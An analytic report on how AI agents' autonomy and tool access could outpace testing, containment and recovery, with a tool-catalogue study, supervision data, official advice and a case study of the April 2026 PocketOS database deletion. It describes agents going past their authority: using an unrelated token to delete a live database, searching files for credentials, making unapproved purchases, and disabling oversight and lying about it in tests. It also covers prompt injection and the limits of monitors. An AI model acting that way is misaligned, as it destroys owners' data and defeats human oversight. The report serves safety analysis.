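# How autonomy, tool access and critical deployment of frontier AI could outpace testing, containment and recovery

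## Autonomy, permissions and critical use: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. While a chatbot can tell a customer how to return a parcel, an agent can also book the courier, issue the refund and correct the stock record. Companies build agents on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and use them in software engineering, customer service, finance and scientific research. The damage a failing agent does depends on the model and on its owners' decisions about which systems it can change, how long it runs before anyone checks its work, and who relies on the result.

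Much of the vocabulary comes from two international documents, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contributed to both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks, with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities from a meeting of over a hundred participants in May 2026, and has a companion report on managing agents. Its glossary defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt over many steps and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

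### The agent loop

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, breaks the loop into steps. Software first collects an observation, such as a web page, an error message or the contents of a file, and adds any relevant stored notes. The model then proposes an action in a fixed format, naming a tool and supplying its inputs. A checking step compares the proposal with a set of rules. If the proposal passes, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result becomes part of the next observation. An agent repairing a program might read the error log, edit one file, run the tests, find that two still fail, and edit again.

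In a simplified version of Xu's notation, the model draws an action *a* from a probability distribution π(*a* | *o*, *m*), where *o* is the observation and *m* is the retrieved memory. Because the action is sampled, the same situation can produce a different action on another run. Anything that enters *o* can also change the action, including text a stranger has planted on a web page.

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next, which might be a single edit or five hundred. Small errors compound over long runs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes finishes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so 37% is too low, but success still becomes less likely as runs get longer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite an estimate that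 the length of software tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Permissions, persistence and criticality

Permissions are what an agent is technically able to read, change, spend or delete, whatever it was asked to do. Other software enforces these limits, whereas an instruction is text that the model reads. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an agent that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. It also describes a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first. In both cases, the agent's permissions allowed an action that its instructions or training ruled out.

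Many agents also hold a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Storing credentials is one form of persistence, which means keeping memory, access or running processes beyond a single task or session. Because agents can continue after the session of the person who authorised them ends, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials expire, transfer or need fresh approval.

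Deployment criticality is how much harm follows if the system an agent works in fails or is misused. It can vary between uses within the same institution. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, for example, classes a military agent inside a targeting system as high-stakes, but not one that scans and transliterates archive documents.

### One mistake in four settings

An imaginary mail-order pharmacy has 12,000 customers on monthly repeat prescriptions, with orders spread evenly over the month. On 5 December, it asks an AI model to cancel the repeat orders of anyone inactive for six months. The pharmacy's records put the day first, but the model reads the month first. It therefore reads a 3 December order, recorded as 03/12, as one from 12 March, almost nine months ago. The same error makes everyone who ordered in the first five days of December, about 2,000 people, look inactive. The model reads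 dates from the 13th of a month onwards correctly because there is no thirteenth month, so most of the list looks fine.

(a) The model only answers questions. An employee asks for a database query and gets a faulty one, but the model itself has changed nothing. If the employee notices that the query's total is too high, they lose only a few minutes. Otherwise, they manually enter the error into the live system.

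(b) The model edits files in a test system that uses copied records. It cancels 2,000 copied orders, a colleague compares the totals, and the team resets the copy. The firm has found a fault and lost only an hour. But if the test customers all have dates late in the month, the test passes despite the fault.

(c) The model edits the live system with human approval. A manager who checks a few of the names finds people who ordered this week and rejects the edit, but one who trusts the total approves it. Even then, somebody knows what changed and when, and can reverse it that afternoon, well before the next parcels are due.

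(d) The model runs unattended overnight with stored credentials. It cancels the orders, releases the tablets set aside for them and cuts the next order to the wholesaler. These steps would be sensible if the customers had really left. The missing parcels were due in early January, so the first complaints arrive about four weeks after the run. Restoring the backup of 5 December would now erase four weeks of genuine orders, so staff have to merge two sets of records by hand while stock runs short. Some patients have already missed doses, which restoring the data cannot undo.

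The model would get the same score on a test of date handling in all four settings. What differs is the surroundings, and their effects multiply. A crude estimate of the harm from one kind of mistake is

harm ≈ *N* × *r* × *T* × *h*

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* the harmful actions each takes per day, *T* the number of days before someone able to stop them finds out (the detection delay), and *h* the harm per action. Autonomy raises *T*, and also *r*, since nobody vets the individual steps. Permissions and criticality raise *h*. Going from a two-hour delay to a four-week delay multiplies *T* by 336. Double the agents, the delay and the harm per action together, and the total rises eightfold.

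The product also shows where a small change helps most. Making the agent read-only would remove nearly all of this harm, though an agent that can read patient records can still leak them. If the agent worked for a gardening magazine instead of the pharmacy, the same failure would mean that 2,000 people missed an issue. The formula is only an aid to thought, and its terms are not independent. An organisation that trusts an agent enough to let it work unsupervised will probably give it wider access too.

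### Misuse, error and overreach

Harm from agents has three sources, and they call for different remedies.

The first is misuse by people, as when a criminal uses an agent to attack a bank. Developers can monitor accounts and use classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or actions and block those flagged as dangerous. This screening works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control. An attacker can also misuse someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a website or database so that an agent that reads them acts against its own user.

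The pharmacy case is an example of agent error. Nobody wanted the result, and a more competent model would have avoided it. Better testing and the ability to undo changes both help.

Overreach occurs when an agent goes beyond its authority in pursuing its assigned task. Greater competence does not prevent this and may make it worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways round an obstacle. Even without a hidden purpose, a strong tendency to keep trying when the task is blocked (task persistence, as distinct from persistence) is enough to cause overreach if the agent's permissions allow it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Because such an instruction encourages this behaviour, the tests show that models are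 capable of it but provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

Overreach on this scale falls far short of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about whether that could happen. Sceptics hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes loss of control from "deviation", its term for events that are easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase both count as deviation.

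### Evaluation, containment and recovery

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave, before or during its use. It can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note. If an agent passes 1,000 independent trials without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 harmful actions in a million. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is its weakest assumption. Testers cannot list in advance every rewording that might get past a model's safety training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough with some models.

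Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, also makes test results harder to trust. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model voiced that suspicion so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as intended.

Containment means limits that stop an agent's actions from reaching systems outside its task. One form is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox must limit both the files an agent can change and the network it can reach, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to either one to get around limits on the other. Another form is least privilege, which means granting only the access the current task requires. Xu adds that safeguards should depend on an action's consequences, so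 that read-only queries can run with little checking, while payments, deployments and other irreversible steps trigger further verification or human confirmation.

Containment cannot prevent harm that an agent does with the permissions its task requires. The pharmacy's agent needed permission to cancel orders, and it did harm by cancelling them. Human approval can also fail, because people who have seen a hundred sound requests tend to approve the next one without checking it carefully.

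Containment also lags because teams grant permissions one at a time. A team lets an agent read email, then the calendar, then the invoices, then the payment system, each time for a good reason, and nobody reviews the combined access. The evidence for this habit is indirect. Huawei's cloud division warned users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in 2026, against granting permissions with a single click to save time. A Chinese industry alliance recommended periodic reviews of what such agents can do. This advice suggests that both organizations have seen the problem, but it doesn't show how common it is.

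Recovery means restoring data, service and trust after harm. It is the only one of the three that still works when nobody foresaw the failure, but it can't undo every harm. A backup can restore records, for example, but it can't make a leaked secret private again or reverse the effects of a missed dose of medicine. One organisation's recovery also depends on that of others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Agents add a risk of common-cause failure, in which several services fail at once because they depend on the same thing, such as a single widely used model.

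Organisations have little incentive to rehearse any of this. A realistic drill takes staff away from their work and may interrupt a healthy service, and a successful one produces no visible benefit. Yet until somebody has restored a system from its backup, nobody knows how long that takes or whether it works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little research on how well measures for absorbing and recovering from AI-related harm work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made societal resilience a separate fourth pillar of their agenda only in 2026, arguing that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

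### The claim and the case against it

Exposure is the harm that agents could cause, given their number, autonomy and permissions, and how critical their surroundings are. Safeguards are anything that makes that harm less likely or less severe. This report examines the claim that if organisations extend agents' autonomy, permissions and critical duties faster than they improve evaluation, containment and recovery, the harm agents could cause will outgrow the ability to test for it, contain it and repair it.

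Stated that way, the second half follows almost directly from the first. People disagree about whether the "if" describes what organisations are doing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues think it does, because they judge that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. This is an opinion, not a measurement, from well-informed people who are also arguing for more safety research. Competition makes it somewhat plausible, since a firm that delays a release for further testing can lose customers to a firm that does not.

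The opposing view is that caution already slows adoption, so exposure grows more slowly than the models' abilities would allow. It also holds that ordinary security practices that predate AI agents, such as least privilege, separated networks, offline backups and human sign-off, limit the harm from a bad action whatever its cause. The Singapore Consensus offers support for both arguments. It calls worries about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents, and judges that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. Defenders can also use AI. Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025.

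Neither part is decisive. The same contributors describe agents that people already run with broad access to private storage and email accounts, so caution is at best uneven. The word "preventable" supports both sides, because the methods existed but the people responsible had not applied them. The opposing claim holds only if organisations adopt those methods about as fast as they grant new access.

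## What agents are connected to: a study of 177,000 tools and official advice

Exposure depends first on what agents can reach, and outsiders can see little of that. The largest public count so far, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein is a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

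A tool here is a single function that an agent can call, such as "read file" or "send email". All the tools in the study use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent work with any compatible tool. Developers bundle related tools into small programs called MCP servers, which contain about nine tools on average. A server for a mail service might give an agent separate tools for searching the inbox, sending messages and deleting them.

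### How the study sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which users give to show interest. Adding entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, then used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read each project's description and discard projects that were only documentation or named no clear tools. This left 19,388 servers.

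The same model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, clicking a button on a website or sending a payment. As a check, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 entries without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on the type of tool 81% of the time.

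| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something) | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the tools developers publish can only read, but most downloads are of tools that can act. These action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

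General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, account for much of the change. They make up only 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers include some ability to act. Rules are much harder to write for a browser tool than for a tool that issues refunds through one payment service. The refund tool's worst case is obvious, while the browser tool can do almost anything its owner could do on any site where the owner has logged in.

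The 65% doesn't measure danger, though, because "action" covers both saving a text file in a project folder and transferring cryptocurrency. A perception tool can also do damage if it reads a patient's medical record and the agent passes it on.

### What a download can show

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download records from NPM and PyPI, public repositories of JavaScript and Python code. These servers made up a fifth of the total and offered about a quarter of the tools. Download counts can include installations that developers soon abandon, and they omit remotely hosted servers and privately stored copies. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production.

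The libraries count installations of servers, and Stein treats each installation as a single use of every tool on that server. If a file server has two tools that read and five that write, a developer who installs it only to search old documents adds two to the perception column and five to the action column. The 65% is therefore the share of installed abilities that can change something, and it doesn't directly measure how often agents changed anything. "Usage" is a misleading name for this share, though it may even be the better measure of exposure, which is about what agents could do.

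Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. Thirteen servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, and the top thirteen on PyPI account for 43% of downloads there. Stein acknowledges that a few wrong labels on popular products would shift the totals.

The growth figures warrant the most caution. Stein counts about 4,888 tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase, while downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. But MCP only appeared in November 2024, so a company that had already connected a model to its calendar by other means and then switched to MCP would count as new growth, although its agent gained no new access. The totals therefore probably overstate the growth in exposure, by an unknown amount. The shift from tools that read to tools that act is better evidence, because a change of standard doesn't obviously favour either kind.

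The study cannot include private tools, which skews its results in the opposite direction. These tools include the connections a bank or a power company builds between an agent and its internal systems, where failure would matter most. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

A tool's description also doesn't show what permissions the tool receives. One company may give a database tool a login that can only read a copy of last month's records, while another may give the same tool an administrator's password to the live system. Both appear in the data as the same tool, but only the second could lead to a database deletion like the one at PocketOS in April 2026.

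The study also has no data on which tools a single agent holds at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email agent with all three can read a message from a stranger, follow instructions hidden in it, and forward the contents of the inbox. Each tool would look ordinary in a catalogue, so finding the danger requires knowing which tools the agent has together.

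### Finance and other high-stakes fields

Software accounts for 67% of the tools in the catalogue and 90% of the server downloads. To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used a survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools match occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration.

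Finance is the main exception to the overall pattern, with more action tools than expected. Stein also found servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. Even in these fields, most tools handle the less consequential tasks. For instance, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

However, a job's rating is a poor measure of how critical a deployment is. A systems administrator gets the same middling score whether the systems belong to a hospital or a magazine. The finding that most tools are "medium-stakes" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

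Stein examined payments most closely. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase, while tools of all kinds multiplied 36-fold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts servers and the other tools, but they suggest that payment tools grew about as fast as tools overall. Even so, anyone who wants an agent that spends money now has many servers to choose from.

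The share of new servers showing traces of an AI coding agent's help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures may be undercounts, because the method only detects help that leaves a label. Programmers' time is becoming less of a limit on how many tools exist. Public tools can also appear before the major AI companies release their own. The study found an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. This example supports Stein's view that the catalogue gives early warning of wider use, though one case doesn't establish a typical lag.

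### How long agents run and who is watching

None of this shows how closely people supervise their agents. Most of the public data on that comes from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

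The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed. In that case, autonomy can keep rising for some time even if models stop improving.

Minutes are a crude measure because a faster model does more work in each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead counted actions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

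In the same study, sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of the total. This shift seems to increase exposure more than the percentages suggest, because a mistake in a deployment may reach customers at once, while a mistake in a draft program can be caught in review first.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would accept 95% of requests if 95% were sound. The share of bad requests that users accept is a better measure of how carefully they review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends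 testing this by slipping known failures into the queue and counting how many get through.

Anthropic has run a comparable test on the classifier that can now approve actions in the user's place. The company collected 52 real cases from its employees' sessions in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier let through 17%, or about nine. The sample is small, but it provides an error rate for the classifier, which the 93% figure does not do for human approvers.

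As users gain experience, they manually approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for programming, where a failed test quickly exposes an error. But interrupting an agent only prevents further actions, so this style of supervision relies heavily on being able to undo what it has already done.

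Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human involved is probably lower. That share also falls as tasks get harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

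Over a long run, the 0.8% compounds just as small errors do. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

Real actions aren't independent, and many irreversible ones are as mundane as sending an email to a customer.

The largest gap in these data concerns unattended agents, which matter most here. Both sets of Claude Code figures cover interactive sessions, in which somebody gives instructions and can respond. The June study excludes non-interactive use, although it describes this as a substantial share of activity. The sample of customers' tool calls may well include unattended agents, but Anthropic cannot reliably link those calls into sessions, so it can't tell how long such agents run. An agent like the imaginary pharmacy's, working alone overnight, would therefore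 not appear in the figures on running time. These data also cover only one company's customers.

### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, two American government agencies and the national cyber centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice for organisations that build or use agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five groups.

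The agencies begin with privilege risks, which they illustrate with a fictional purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all the agent's permissions, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carries out these actions, the logs look normal and nobody notices for some time. Excessive permissions have therefore raised two terms in the earlier formula, the harm per action and the detection delay.

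Design and configuration risks include systems that check a permission only at start-up, so an agent keeps acting on an approval that should have lapsed. As an example of behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running and switches off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another and an error in one spreads to the rest. Accountability risks arise when several agents each make part of a decision and the logs are fragmented, so investigators can't work out which part went wrong.

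The guidance says agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Yet it recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. If the agencies are right about current use, some organisations were already doing what they advise against. The guidance names no such deployments and gives no count, so it is evidence of the agencies' concern but not of the size of the problem.

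Under the official advice, a human should approve high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, before an agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should extend an agent's access in stages and cut it back after failures. Until security practices and testing methods mature, they should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

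The agencies write that the limitations of existing evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An organisation that can't predict what its agent will do needs to be able to reverse the agent's actions. But keeping backups, holding actions in a queue and waiting for a human all use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The advice is also voluntary, and the agencies offer no evidence about how many organisations follow it.

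In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The harm was trivial, but private users have no risk department, which at a company would probably have asked about this kind of action before the company deployed the agent.

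### Risk assessors as a brake

Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems inside companies never get beyond the experimental stage, because risk assessors will not authorise live use of behaviour that they can't characterise or guarantee. Conventional risk management requires a complete list of what a new system will do, so that assessors can examine each activity. There is no such list for a general-purpose agent, which may also act differently in identical situations.

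The usual solution is to restrict the agent until a list becomes possible. Two kinds of deployment were common among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted: internal assistants whose output a person or a program can check, such as coding agents, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict limits, such as one that extracts information from insurance documents. Even most of the start-ups they knew of were selling tightly limited agents. Stein cites a survey by Melissa Pan and colleagues that lends this some support. In it, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a human stepped in.

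This is the best evidence against the claim that exposure is outpacing evaluation. It shows organisations declining to extend permissions because they cannot yet evaluate the result, as a working safeguard should. But the evidence is rather weak. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial companies, and they don't say how many systems "many" refers to or how long the refusals last. Firms with mature risk departments are also more likely to refuse than firms without them.

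The brake also has gaps. Consumers can approve their own agents, as the gym user did. Software suppliers are adding agents to everyday office products, so non-technical staff get access to them by default. Assessing an agent before launch offers little protection if its permissions grow afterwards.

Exposure therefore seems to be growing faster in some areas than in others. It is growing quickly in software development, where more tools can take actions, the longest unattended runs are getting longer, and agents do more work on live systems. Consumer use meets little institutional resistance. In regulated businesses such as banking and insurance, the number of agents may rise while assessors limit the damage each one can do, so total potential damage could grow much more slowly than Stein's 36-fold figure suggests. There is too little public evidence to estimate the pace for power, water,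 health and defence systems. An estimate would need the number of agents that can change live critical systems without prior approval, which none of these sources provides.

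## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent the company was using deleted its live database with a credential that nobody at PocketOS knew could delete anything.

Most of the public story comes from a long post on X by the founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote it after contacting lawyers, while the last three months of data were still missing. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from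 Cursor's maker or from Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the main events but differ over credentials and backups, where each had an interest in defending his own company.

### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its login details did not match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live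 database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

The deletion happened on 24 April, though press coverage can make it look later. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is dated 27 April.

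Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so detection was much faster than the four weeks it took in the imaginary pharmacy. This speed did not reduce the harm, because a single action had already done all of it.

On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

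### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, rightly advised treating such details skeptically. A model asked to explain an earlier action has no dependable access to whatever produced it. It writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which in this case included a question from a user who had just lost a database. A log could confirm that nobody requested a deletion, or that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not that the agent had guessed.

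If the agent did guess, the deletion was partly a mistake that clearer labels or a better model might have prevented. Otherwise, the agent may simply have been removing an obstacle. Either way, it overreached by using a token meant for another job. Anthropic hides Claude's own messages from the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions, so that a persuasive excuse from the agent can't lead to a bad decision. Investigators have a similar reason to rely on the log rather than the agent's apology.

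Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) described a safeguard against destructive commands in general. But the rule that the agent quoted in its "confession" covers destructive *git* commands, which alter the stored history of program code, and a request to a hosting company isn't a git command. Crane says that PocketOS had its own project rules too, but doesn't quote them, so the written rules may have had a gap. Filling it would have been worthwhile, though Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

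About a month earlier, Anthropic, a much larger operator, had described similar behaviour among its own staff's agents. In one case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, which is also how the PocketOS incident began. In another case, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. These accounts are brief entries from an internal log and omit the timings, damage and recovery that a post-mortem would cover. The American Bazaar had also reported that Opus 4.6 found and used other people's access tokens in Anthropic's tests. Testing had therefore caught this tendency before April, but that did not protect anyone whose tokens an agent could still reach.

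### Which change would have saved the data

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented this deletion whatever the model did, but Railway didn't offer one. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that PocketOS had the broadest type partly because Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

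Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single environment such as staging. These types limit where a token works, but not which actions it allows there. If PocketOS needed the token for web addresses on its live service, as seems likely, even the narrowest type would probably have let the agent delete the live volume.

PocketOS could still have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. flyingpenguin's *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*, a security commentary, blames the company for storing a token without knowing what it gave access to. That is fair, since any token an agent can read is in practice one of its permissions, but it is a lot to expect of a small firm when the supplier doesn't offer a safer token. Customers had asked for one, including a customer in *api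 token read only access*, a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, who wanted a read-only token specifically for working with AI agents.

A confirmation step would probably have prevented the deletion, depending on its design. Crane wants one that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name. Crane would surely have refused a text message that named the live database, but might well have approved one that described a staging volume. People are not very reliable at judging such requests. Anthropic examined flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and reported, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that its classifier led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval did. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still not have prevented the action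 in 11% of cases.

Under delayed deletion, the provider takes a volume out of use but erases it only after a set period, during which the owner can cancel. The request would still have gone through and the rental firms would have lost access for a while, but Crane noticed within ten minutes and could have undone the deletion.

Railway already had such a system, which Abdelwahab had described publicly by February. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours. But deletions made through the programming interface, which scripts and agents use, took effect immediately. The agent used that interface, so the safeguard did not apply.

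A nightly backup stored elsewhere would have reduced PocketOS's loss to at most a day of bookings, plus the time needed to restore the copy. Railway had stated in its documentation months before that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping the live system and losing the backups too.

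This kind of protection long predates agents. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a backup held with another company saved the data. Google's own copies in other regions had not protected against the deletion.

The action-limited token is thus the only change that would certainly have blocked this request. But it would have protected PocketOS only against that token, and an agent that searches for credentials may find another. Delayed deletion, an easy way to provide the reversibility that the six cyber agencies recommend, works whichever token the agent finds and also covers an engineer's mistakes. If Railway could have made only one change in advance, delayed deletion was probably the better choice, even though it would not have blocked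 the request.

### Three days to full recovery

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage, as did the OECD's AI-generated summary. According to Crane's post, Railway still couldn't say more than 30 hours after the deletion whether it could recover the data, but by then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup with large gaps. Basic service therefore returned in less than the reported 30 hours, while the missing records took longer.

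On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of fire or hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. This may explain some of the confusion, but it hardly explains why Railway took three days to find out what backups it had.

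PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. Ten days before the deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai asked Railway in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026) for any snapshot of three months of lost data. Railway's support bot replied that the only snapshots were those customers set up themselves. Either the bot was wrong or the disaster backups don't cover overwritten volumes, and customers could not tell which.

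Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide, advises customers to rehearse a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. For PocketOS on that Saturday, the restore took roughly a day and the copy was roughly three months old. A rehearsal in March would have revealed the old copy while there was still time to make a new one. Because recovery came late, the rental firms had presumably been entering new bookings into the old database all weekend, and these would have had to be merged with the recovered records. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes how PocketOS did this.

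### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Railway now also delays the deletion of the backups.

The delay applies to deleting a volume but not to erasing its contents. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a volume by mistake and learning that the delay doesn't apply to a wiped volume. The same month, a command run inside the database deleted the bookings, customer list and financial records of a company that teaches science to children. Its representative, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received, but was refused because the volume itself was intact. Neither user blames an agent, but an agent with database access can issue the same command.

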